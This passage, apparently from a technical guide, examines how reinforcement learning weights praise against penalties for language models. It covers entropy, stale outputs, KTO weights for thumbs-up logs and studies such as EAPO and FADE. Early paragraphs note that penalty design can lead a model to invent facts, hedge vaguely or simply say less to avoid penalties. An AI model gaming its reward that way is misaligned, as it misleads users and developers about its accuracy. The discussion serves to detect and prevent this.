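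The developer can also penalize vagueness. If leaving out the opening days loses 2 points, naming them is the better choice even with the penalty of 27, because it loses only 1.5 points on average. The penalty for omissions should apply only to facts that the source contains, or it will push the model to invent facts it can't find. It also requires a critic that can identify which facts belong in the summary.

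Hedged wording is harder to score. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, omitting details and asking questions among the ways a model can signal uncertainty, so a developer shouldn't just ban them. But a critic needs a consistent rule for scoring a sentence such as "the children's room may be open on some days". For one model that Moon tested, a language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked only the first sentence for an abstention phrase counted 1%.

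Explanations have the same problem. "The model misread part of the notice" is hard to prove wrong, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model would do with a different notice. If the reward is the gain in prediction accuracy, this vague explanation scores about zero, while a specific but mistaken one can mislead the predictor and score below zero. A heavier penalty for misleading explanations would therefore favour vague ones.

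The training experiments above mostly used questions with checkable answers, so they don't show how quickly a summariser would become vague. A developer can check for vagueness by tracking each version's error rate and how many of the required facts it includes. If both fall after the penalty is increased, the model may only be saying less.

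## During reinforcement learning, should bad outputs count for more than good ones?

A developer can make bad outputs count for more without changing any reward, by multiplying the updates that come from them. The multiplier for updates from good outputs is the positive weight, and the multiplier for updates from bad outputs is the negative weight. Researchers have reported success with a negative weight ten times the positive weight and with a negative weight one-fifth of the positive weight. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what "bad" means and in how old the outputs are. Nearly all the experiments used maths or code, where a program can check the answer.

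### A push up and a push down

With separate weights on the push up for good outputs and the push down for bad ones, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto w^{+}\sum_{i \in \text{good}} |A_i|\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\;-\;w^{-}\sum_{i \in \text{bad}} |A_i|\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $w^{+}$ is the positive weight, $w^{-}$ is the negative weight and $A_i$ is the advantage of output $y_i$. Setting both weights to 1 gives the ordinary update.

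Suppose a policy can finish a sentence in only three ways, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model holds a raw score for each, called a logit, and each probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the logit. If the policy writes A and gets an advantage of +1, an update with a step size of 1 adds 0.4 to A's logit, which is 1 minus A's probability. It subtracts 0.3 from B's logit and 0.1 from C's, which are their own probabilities. An advantage of −1 reverses all three changes. Real steps are far smaller, but the pattern is the same:

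| Update | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Praise for A | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Penalty for A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Praise for C | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Penalty for C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Entropy, $-\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. With three answers, it runs from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

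Rewarding A raises its probability and lowers that of both alternatives, even if one of them is just as good. If A is "on weekdays" and B is "Monday to Friday", B's probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.18, although B is equally correct. Penalizing A spreads its lost probability over B and C, and B gains more because it was already more likely. The penalty doesn't show which alternative is right, so this helps only if the policy already gives the better alternative a higher probability.

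The effect on entropy reverses when the sampled answer is an unlikely one. Praise for C evens out the probabilities, while a penalty for C sends most of its probability to A. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, derive the general relation, which they call the Entropy-Clip Rule. In simplified form, it is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\eta$ is the step size. Entropy falls when likely outputs tend to have high advantages and unlikely ones low advantages. So "praise concentrates and penalties spread" is a good description of updates on outputs the policy often writes, but not of updates on rare ones.

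If entropy falls far enough, the policy gives almost the same output every time, which researchers call entropy collapse. Training then stalls, because it can't reinforce better outputs that the policy no longer produces.

### With unlimited samples, the weights would hardly matter

Suppose A is bad and B and C are good, and the policy writes so many answers that each appears exactly as often as its probability predicts. The average pushes on the three logits are then:

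| Source of the push | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for B (30% of samples) | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Praise for C (10% of samples) | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| All praise | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Penalty for A (60% of samples) | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones push a model in the same direction on any task where each output is either right or wrong. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so making the good outputs more likely as a group is the same change as making the bad ones less likely. Changing the weights therefore changes only the size of the step. A positive weight of 0.1 and a negative weight of 1 give 1.1 times the push of either kind alone at a weight of 1, while equal weights of 1 give 2 times the push.

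The weights also change the balance between prompts when training subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $p$ of the outputs for a prompt are good, each good output has an advantage of $1-p$ and each bad one has $-p$. The weights then multiply the ordinary push for that prompt by

$$w^{+}(1-p) + w^{-}p$$

With a positive weight of 1 and a negative weight of 5, this comes to 4.6 for a prompt where 90% of outputs are good and 1.4 for a prompt where 10% are good. A heavy negative weight therefore concentrates training on the few remaining failures in tasks the policy mostly handles well.

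The equality also fails for open-ended outputs because their rewards come on a scale. Suppose a plain style of summary always scores 0.6, while an ambitious style scores 1.0 half the time and 0.3 the other half. With a baseline of 0.6, the ambitious style has an average advantage of +0.05, so training favours it. Multiplying negative advantages by 5 changes that average to (0.4 − 5 × 0.3)/2, or −0.55, so training favours the plain style. Even with unlimited samples, a heavier negative weight would make this policy more cautious, rather like raising the penalty for a bad answer when the model can abstain. That may suit a medical summary, but the developer should choose it knowingly, because it changes the goal of training as well as its speed.

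### How finite samples and the optimiser change the picture

Real training uses a handful of outputs per prompt. If the policy writes four, the chance that C is not among them is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Any praise for B in such a group makes C less likely, even if C is good. Praise for C in the groups that include it makes up for this on average. But if C is missing from several groups in a row, it becomes less likely to appear in later ones, and the policy may eventually stop writing it. A penalty for A doesn't have this problem, since it makes both B and C more likely whether or not the policy wrote them.

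Although this favours heavier penalties, reducing noise in the update can be a reason to give good outputs more weight. Decugis and colleagues calculated which weights make the update least noisy for right-or-wrong rewards. If the squared size of the gradient from a bad output is on average $\nu$ times that from a good one, multiplying the group-relative penalties by $1/\nu$ minimises the noise. If $\nu$ is 2, each failure should count half as much. Longer outputs tend to produce larger gradients, and failed attempts at maths and code are often long, so $\nu$ may be above 1 for those tasks. A bad summary may be no longer than a good one, so for summaries this argument for smaller penalties could be weak or even favour larger ones.

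The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the model's weights, also matters. Each output is a series of tokens, or fragments of text, chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands, most of which never appear in the sampled outputs. Praise for an output pushes these unsampled tokens down slightly, and a penalty pushes them up slightly. With equal weights and a group-average baseline, the pushes cancel. If penalties have more weight, a small upward push remains on every unsampled token, including ones that would make no sense in the sentence.

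Under plain gradient descent, that push is negligible because it is proportional to each token's tiny probability. But most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales updates so that small, consistent gradients produce steps about as large as big ones do. Decugis and colleagues show that Adam can therefore raise all the unsampled tokens together. This can restore variety to a policy that has become too repetitive, but if it goes on too long, it overwhelms what the policy has learned.

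### Training on mistakes alone

Interest in negative weights largely goes back to Zhu, Xia and colleagues' *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained models on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each and a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, learned from both, with right answers weighted by 0.1.

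They then measured how many problems each model could solve in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a broad set of problems, and AIME 2025, a difficult competition:

| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
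| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Positive weight of 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| Group relative policy optimization | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The model that was penalized for wrong answers but never rewarded for right ones still improved its first-attempt score on MATH by 12.5 points. The untrained model already found a right answer to almost every problem within 256 attempts, so making wrong answers less likely left more probability for right ones. Training only on right answers also improved the first-attempt score, but it made the model less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. That model's entropy fell quickly during training, while the entropy of the model trained only on wrong answers stayed close to its starting level.

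With a single attempt, the reduced positive weight was only 0.3 points better than group relative policy optimization, the standard method. Its advantage was larger over many attempts, but the AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is one problem. Zhu and colleagues used only one reduced weight, 0.1, so the results don't show that ten to one is the best ratio.

For another model, Qwen3-4B, learning from right answers alone did not improve its results. Learning from wrong answers alone raised its one-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches when allowed to reason at length first. The standard method raised it to 93.9%.

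Penalizing a wrong answer also penalizes the ordinary words in it that the model should keep using. This did less harm than one might expect because the push on a token's logit shrinks as its probability approaches 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01 and one with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.4, so most of the penalty falls on the choices the model was unsure about. Training also slows as the model improves, because it is no longer penalized for mistakes it has stopped making. Even so, learning only from wrong answers began to harm performance after hundreds of updates, while the version that also rewarded correct answers slightly kept its gains.

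*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) built on this by keeping a constant penalty for wrong answers and shrinking the reward for correct answers to problems the model usually gets right. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 77.2% of problems in one attempt with this method and 76.3% with Weighted-REINFORCE.

They also tried it outside maths, on a model at the retailer JD.com that labels products as irrelevant, partially relevant or fully relevant to a search. After standard training, 5.8% of the products the model called fully relevant were ones people had marked as irrelevant, compared with 5.4% after the new method. In a two-day live test, clicks per advertisement shown rose by 0.22%, but the test compared the new system with the existing one, not with standard training. The task also has fixed labels, which makes it more like maths than summarising.

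The maths results are hard to apply to summaries for two reasons. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is useful if a program can find the right attempt, but someone who asks for a summary usually reads only one. Also, a wrong maths answer is wrong regardless of the other answers. But Zhu and colleagues point out that when a reward model scores the outputs, subtracting the average score can turn an output from good to bad if the others improve. They did not test rewards on a scale.

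### A test on open-ended medical questions

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, carried out such a test at Baidu. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two Chinese sets of medical questions. RJUA covers urology, and CMD contains dialogues from five hospital departments. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and each answer's reward combined four scores:

- whether the answer followed the required format
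- how far its wording overlapped with a reference answer, measured by a version of ROUGE
- how relevant a ranking model considered it to the reference answer
- how highly a judge graded the reasoning that came before it.

An answer counted as good if its reward was at or above the average of the four, and bad if it was below. This rule needs no fixed standard, and group relative policy optimization also switches from reinforcing answers to penalizing them at the average. But, as with the four library summaries, one unusually good or bad answer can shift the average and change which of the others count as good.

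With a boundary like this, some answers fall below the average unless all four scores are equal, so penalties never run out, unlike in maths. Late in training, many of the "bad" answers may be usable.

Critic error adds to the problem of weighting bad outputs more heavily. Suppose two answers are equally good, and noise in the critic gives each an advantage of +1 half the time and −1 the other half. With equal weights, the pushes cancel on average. If negative advantages count five times as much, each answer gets an average push of (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Training then drives the policy away from whatever it writes, good or bad, and towards things it has not tried.

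Zeng and colleagues began by comparing training on good answers only, on bad answers only, and on both with equal weights:

| Training | RJUA overlap | RJUA relevance | RJUA judge | CMD overlap | CMD relevance | CMD judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equal weights | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| Good answers only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Bad answers only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

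Training on bad answers alone gave the most overlap with the reference on both datasets, but the judge ranked the methods quite differently. On CMD, it gave 0.783 to the model trained only on good answers and 0.544 to the one trained only on bad answers. On RJUA, training only on good answers also scored higher than training only on bad ones, though by a smaller margin, and weighting the two equally scored slightly higher than either.

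The judge's score is probably a better measure of what a patient needs than overlap with a reference. The judge is told to base 80% of its score on factual accuracy, completeness and safety, whereas overlap is weak evidence that the facts are right. Zeng and colleagues also treat higher overlap as a sign of diversity, but a model could achieve it by writing the same reference-like answer every time. However, the judge has its own biases, and a judge's grade was also part of the reward. The study has no human ratings to settle which measure is more reliable.

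Answers also became shorter when the model learned only from good ones and longer when it learned only from bad ones. Length can influence both judges and overlap scores, so it alone may explain some of the difference between the measures.

### Where the one-to-five ratio comes from

Zeng and colleagues then varied the weights in two sweeps. In one, they fixed the positive weight at 1 and tried negative weights from 0.05 to 5. In the other, they fixed the negative weight at 1 and varied the positive weight over the same range. They conclude that the best ratio of positive to negative weight is about 1:5. These are the most relevant runs:

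| Positive weight | Negative weight | RJUA overlap | RJUA relevance | CMD overlap | CMD relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 | 0.184 | 0.787 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 | 0.187 | 0.793 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 | 0.186 | 0.754 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 | 0.185 | 0.808 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 | 0.194 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 | 0.173 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 | 0.170 | 0.763 |

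On RJUA, both sweeps did best at a ratio of 1:5, one with weights of 0.2 and 1 and the other with weights five times as large, 1 and 5. Zeng and colleagues describe this as two independent experiments reaching the same answer, but if they used an optimiser like Adam, which largely cancels a uniform change of scale, the two runs may be nearly the same experiment. The sweep that reached a negative weight of 5 also tried nothing larger, so it can't show whether 10 would have been better.

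The gains are not much larger than the differences between similar runs. On RJUA, two runs with a ratio of 5:1 scored 0.274 and 0.302 for overlap, a gap of 0.028, and two results for equal weights were 0.301 and 0.312. Moving from equal weights to 1:5 raised overlap by 0.023 to 0.036, depending on the runs compared. On CMD, the 1:5 runs had almost the same overlap as equal weights, and one had clearly lower relevance. Positive weights of 0.05 and 0.1 gave the highest overlap and relevance there.

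A bigger problem is that Zeng and colleagues chose the ratio using only overlap and relevance, and they report no judge's score for any run with unequal weights. Learning from bad answers had already done well on overlap and badly with the judge, so a search that leaves out the judge's score will tend to favour a heavy negative weight. On RJUA, equal weights beat learning from bad answers alone, by 0.677 to 0.667, when the average included the judge's score. When Zeng and colleagues replaced that score with the best overlap and relevance from eight attempts, learning from bad answers alone led by 0.662 to 0.655.

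In the sweeps, positive weights at least five times the negative weight rarely did better than equal weights on either measure, and usually did worse. Large positive weights also lowered entropy and shortened answers. A negative weight of 5 led to the highest training reward, but the reward fluctuated a good deal late in training.

### Letting entropy set the positive weight

No fixed weight kept entropy steady throughout training, so Zeng and colleagues propose changing the positive weight as entropy changes. Their method, EAPO, keeps the negative weight at 1 and sets the positive weight at step $t$ to

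$$w^{+}_t = \text{clip}\!\left(w_0\,\frac{H_t}{H_0},\;0,\;2\right)$$

where $H_t$ is the current entropy, $H_0$ is the entropy at the start and $w_0$ is 0.2. The clip keeps the weight between 0 and 2. Training therefore begins at a ratio of 1:5. If entropy falls by half, the positive weight drops to 0.1 and praise has less power to concentrate the policy further. If entropy doubles, the weight rises to 0.4 and praise pulls the policy back together.

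EAPO kept entropy steady in training runs where a fixed positive weight of 0.2 let it grow out of control and equal weights let it collapse. But its answers were no better than those from the best fixed weights. On RJUA, EAPO scored 0.664, averaged over overlap and relevance for one attempt and for the best of eight, while the fixed weights of 0.2 and 1 scored 0.672. The paper's main comparison doesn't show this because it uses a fixed positive weight of 0.1, which scored 0.661.

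EAPO is less sensitive to the starting weight. When Zeng and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, overlap on RJUA varied by 0.074 with fixed weights and by only 0.011 with EAPO. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EAPO had the best average, 0.675, against 0.657 for equal weights. Learning from bad answers only was the worst method for that model, at 0.614, although it had been one of the better ones for Qwen3-8B. So a weight that works for one model may be a poor choice for another, and an adaptive rule could save a developer some of the computing needed to find a good one. Whether EAPO's answers are medically better is still unknown, because no judge has scored them.

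### The case for starting with equal weights

Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal weights and making failures count for more only if entropy collapses. They base this on programming, maths and software tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, using models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. To study the balance, they developed AsymGRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides every negative advantage by $\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 1 keeps the weights equal and 0.5 doubles the negative weight.

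These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems:

| Training | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Equal weights | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| Double weight on failures | 35.7% | 60.5% |
| Equal weights, with more weight on harder problems | 40.3% | 66.0% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% |

Ignoring failures did much worse than weighting them equally with successes, which agrees with the maths results. Doubling the weight of failures did not help, although the 1.7-point drop in one attempt is within the margin of error. On AIME 2024, the model trained with double weight scored 5.2 points higher than the one trained with equal weights, but that is only about one standard deviation.

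Putting more weight on harder problems helped more than changing the balance between successes and failures. FADE, which Decugis and colleagues propose, does both. It concentrates on problems whose success rate is close to the policy's current average, and sets $\delta$ from entropy:

$$\delta = \text{clip}\big(1 + H - H^{*},\;0.3,\;1\big)$$

where $H$ is a running average of the entropy and $H^{*}$ is a target, usually about half the starting entropy. As long as entropy stays at or above the target, $\delta$ is 1 and the weights are equal. If the target is 1.0 and entropy falls to 0.6, $\delta$ becomes 0.6 and failures count about 1.7 times as much. They can never count more than 3.3 times as much. Most of FADE's gain over equal weights probably comes from its choice of problems, since weighting harder problems alone achieved 2.9 of the 3.3 points in one attempt.

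FADE and EAPO both shift the balance towards penalties when entropy falls, but EAPO starts with penalties counting five times as much as praise, while FADE starts with the two equal. No experiment has compared them on the same open-ended task. Equal weights seem the safer starting point for summaries, because the evidence for the 1:5 ratio comes from overlap with reference answers and from one of two datasets.

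The right balance also seems to depend on the model. Decugis and colleagues used a $\delta$ of 0.3 or 0.5 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for one with 32 billion. They argue that a small model's successes rely on a few brittle patterns, so rewarding those successes speeds up collapse. When they weighted penalties too heavily for the small model, its updates stopped depending on the prompt, and it no longer learned what distinguished a success from a failure.

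Across the runs in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, models with higher entropy tended to produce less diverse solutions, so a developer shouldn't pursue high entropy for its own sake or use it to measure variety. A policy can spread its probability over many odd word choices while still organising every summary in the same way. For summaries, it makes sense to watch entropy for sudden falls but to judge variety by comparing several outputs for the same prompt.

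### When the outputs are old

All of this assumes that the current policy generated the outputs it is being trained on. To save time, many systems generate outputs on some computers with a slightly older version of the policy while other computers continue training. Penalizing these stale outputs is much riskier than penalizing fresh ones.

Suppose an earlier version of the three-answer policy wrote C half the time, and the current one writes it 10% of the time. C is bad, and each penalty pushes its logit down by 0.9. If we train on fresh outputs from the current policy, C appears in 10% of them, so the average push per output is 0.09. If we train on stale outputs from the earlier version, C appears in half of them and the average push is 0.45, five times as strong, even though the current policy already rarely writes C. As the earlier table shows, penalizing an unlikely answer also concentrates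 probability on the most likely one.

The standard correction multiplies each update by the output's current probability divided by its probability under the older version that wrote it. Here the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which brings the average push back to 0.09. The correction requires the system to record the old probabilities accurately for every token, which is awkward when different computers run different versions.

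In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train without those records. In their tests on maths problems, training with equal weights and no correction collapsed for all three models. Multiplying negative advantages by 0.2 kept training stable. They also developed an adaptive version, ASymPO, which divides each answer's loss by the average negative log-probability of its tokens under the current policy. Suppose that average is 2.0 for a stale bad answer and 0.5 for a good one. If their advantages are the same size, the bad answer would normally contribute four times as much to the loss, but after the division they contribute equally.

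| Average accuracy on six maths tests | Standard correction | Negative weight of 0.2 | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.5% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.1% |

A negative weight of 0.2 makes praise count five times as much as penalties, the reverse of the ratio that Zeng and colleagues recommend. The two results are compatible because the Baidu team trained on newly written answers, while Liu and colleagues trained on stale ones without correcting for their age. The standard correction did about as well as either of the new methods, so a developer who can record the old probabilities has little reason to reduce the negative weight just because the answers are stale.

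Xi and colleagues, who also used maths problems, found that even with the correction, entropy fell faster as the outputs became staler, and training sometimes collapsed. Bad outputs accounted for most of the loss, partly because the model wrote longer answers to problems it failed and partly because it failed often early in training.

The standard method also limits how far an update can move the policy, by ignoring a token once its probability has changed too much since an older version of the policy generated it. Xi and colleagues found that these limits excluded many unlikely tokens in good outputs, and that training on those tokens would have raised entropy. When they loosened the limit for bad outputs to include more of their unlikely tokens, entropy collapsed sooner and accuracy fell.

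Their method, BAPO, adjusts the limits at every update until good outputs supply at least 40% of the loss, or until the limits reach a fixed bound. It keeps more unlikely tokens from good outputs and discards more from bad ones. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% with BAPO and 59.2% with the standard method, while a 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% with BAPO and 78.8% with the standard method. These gains are at most about one problem out of 30, though Xi and colleagues averaged each score over 16 runs. The more stable training is probably more useful than the higher scores.

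User ratings are always at least slightly stale, because people can react to an output only after a model has written it. Cursor kept that delay short by rapidly retraining its Tab model. A company log built up over months contains outputs from several older models, often without recorded probabilities, so weighting negative feedback heavily is riskier there than in any of these experiments.

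## How should a stored log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down be weighted?

Suppose the library's summariser has run for a year and collected 10,000 rated replies, 9,000 with a thumbs-up and 1,000 with a thumbs-down. Each log entry holds one prompt, one reply and one rating, with no other replies to compare. Fresh samples, which the policy writes during training, usually come in groups for the same prompt, so training can compare them. Training on fresh samples also stops penalising a bad reply once the policy stops writing it. With a log, the same 1,000 bad replies come up on every pass through the data, even if the current model would never write them.

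Developers often train on stored data with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and widens the gap between the probabilities of a preferred reply and a rejected one. DPO requires both replies to answer the same prompt. The library could pair an upvoted summary with a downvoted one, but the two would usually summarise different notices.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reply. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

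### How KTO scores one rated reply

KTO starts from the log-ratio, which measures how much training has changed the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The log-ratio therefore starts at 0 and rises if training makes the reply more likely.

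KTO then compares $r$ with a reference point, $z_0$, the average log-ratio of the replies that the policy currently writes. If training makes an upvoted reply more likely only through a crude change that affects many other replies, $z_0$ also rises, and $r$ increases little relative to it. Sampling new replies to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with replies from other entries in the same batch. It replaces a negative estimate with 0. All entries in a batch share this reference point, so it can't replace a baseline for each prompt.

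The value of a reply is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens. The positive weight is $\lambda_D$ and the negative weight is $\lambda_U$. The loss is the weight minus the value, so training raises $r$ for upvoted replies and lowers it for downvoted ones.

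Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 2, both weights are 1, and the fluent library summary has a log-ratio of 7. With a thumbs-up, its value is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and its loss is 0.38. With a thumbs-down, its value is 0.38 and its loss is 0.62.

The push on a reply is strongest at the reference point and fades as the curve flattens:

| Distance between $r$ and $z_0$ | Strength of the push, with $\beta = 0.1$ |
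|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 60 | 1% |

A downvote's effect on training fades when the reply has become either much less likely or much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in the second case, because a rating that conflicts so strongly with the rest of the data may be a mistake. But KTO can also ignore a correct rating that is hard to learn from.

### Does human loss aversion justify a heavier penalty?

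Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. The theory gives a gain of size $g$ the value $g^{\alpha}$ and a loss of the same size the value $-\lambda g^{\alpha}$.

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with money, the median person had an $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a $\lambda$ of 2.25. A person with these values who gives both sides of a coin toss equal weight will risk losing $100 only if they could win about $251 or more.

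KTO keeps the reference point and the flattening on both sides of it, but replaces the power curve with $\sigma$ because the exponent made training unstable. It also replaces $\lambda$ with two separate weights, both set to 1 by default, so default KTO has no loss aversion.

The figure of 2.25 is also a poor guide to the negative weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. Even if readers disliked a bad summary 2.25 times as much as they enjoyed a good one, that would not show which update improves the model. Loss-averse readers might also vote more readily when a summary disappoints them. The log would then already contain extra thumbs-down, and a larger weight would count the same aversion twice.

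### Weights for 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down

With both weights at 1, the library's thumbs-up have nine times as much total weight as its thumbs-down. The latest version of the KTO paper recommends choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable replies. If $\lambda_D$ is 1, the ratio is $9/\lambda_U$, so each thumbs-down should have a weight between 6 and 9.

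Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used implementation, recommends a range of 1 to 4/3 instead, which gives weights of 6.75 to 9. It uses an earlier draft's notation for the loss, so the narrower range may also come from that draft. Both weights default to 1 in the software.

A weight of 9 doesn't mean that a bad summary is nine times as important as a good one. It only makes the two classes count equally in total. The negative weight can be split into two parts:

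$$\lambda_U = h \times \frac{n_D}{n_U}\,\lambda_D$$

The fraction corrects for class imbalance, and $h$ is how much the bad class then counts relative to the good one. The recommended range puts $h$ between 2/3 and 1, which slightly favours good replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, but that an $h$ above 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text. If the library decided that bad summaries mattered twice as much as good ones, it would set $h$ to 2 and $\lambda_U$ to 18.

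Even the correction for imbalance affects what the model learns. Suppose users approve of a certain kind of reply with probability $p$. KTO's fading is the same for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on the same reply, so the average push is proportional to

$$\lambda_D\, p - \lambda_U(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)$, which has the same form as the threshold for answering or abstaining. For the library's log, with $\lambda_D$ at 1, the thresholds are:

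| Weight of each thumbs-down | Total weight, up to down | Approval needed for an upward push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 : 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.5 : 1 | 86% |
| 9 | 1 : 1 | 90% |
| 18 | 1 : 2 | 95% |

Balancing the classes therefore has much the same effect as subtracting the log's average approval. Replies approved more than 90% of the time become more likely, and the rest become less likely. That makes sense if better replies to the same prompts exist, but it can also penalise replies because their task is difficult.

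Suppose 8,000 of the ratings are for short notices, with 7,400 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, and the other 2,000 are for council minutes, with 1,600 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down. If each thumbs-down has a weight of 9, the notices have a net score of 7,400 − 5,400 = 2,000, and the minutes have a net score of 1,600 − 3,600 = −2,000. Training would make whatever the summaries of minutes have in common less likely, even if they are as good as anyone could expect. Balancing each task separately would remove this effect by weighting each thumbs-down at about 12.3 for notices and 4 for minutes.

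None of these weights corrects for which users chose to vote, or for a thumbs-down on a true but unwelcome answer. If the library cares most about wrong opening hours, it would do better to have someone check the downvoted summaries for factual errors and raise the weight only for the ones that contain errors.

### How well have researchers tested these weights?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested several positive weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, with the negative weight fixed at 1 and equal numbers of good and bad replies. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

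| Positive weight | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Weighting good and bad replies equally gave the best scores on the maths and reasoning tests. Counting bad replies twice as much as good ones lowered scores by 6.5 points on maths and 22.1 on reasoning, and doubling the weight of good replies also lowered scores. These tests have right answers, so the best balance for summaries could be different. The weights made little difference on two other tests, of general knowledge and programming.

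The team also tested the opposite imbalance from the library's. They discarded 90% of the good replies in a dataset, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and gave each remaining good reply a weight of 13.33. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO. This shows that KTO can work with a lopsided dataset, but when a log has few bad replies and each has a weight of 9, a handful of mistaken thumbs-down can have a large effect.

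Another experiment came closer to a log of single replies. The team trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations. One KTO run kept only one reply per prompt, which left no pairs and 72% less data. GPT-4 picked that model's replies over the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the replies and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals were about 3 to 4 points either way, so the differences are uncertain, but KTO lost little from the cut.

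Ethayarajh and colleagues took their labels from comparison datasets, treating each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in a live product are noisier and depend more on who chose to vote. So although 1 to 1.5 is a reasonable starting range, the library should compare a few weights by having people judge new summaries from each resulting model.

### Why pushing down stored replies can go wrong

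The logarithm of a probability can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit. If a loss rewards the policy for lowering the log-probability of a bad reply, halving that probability from 1% to 0.5% reduces the loss as much as halving it from 0.001% to 0.0005%. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after the policy has effectively stopped producing the reply.

The probability also has to go somewhere. Take the policy from the earlier example, which finishes a sentence with A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose B is the best answer, and the log contains only a thumbs-down for C. If training applies the same penalty on every pass, with a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

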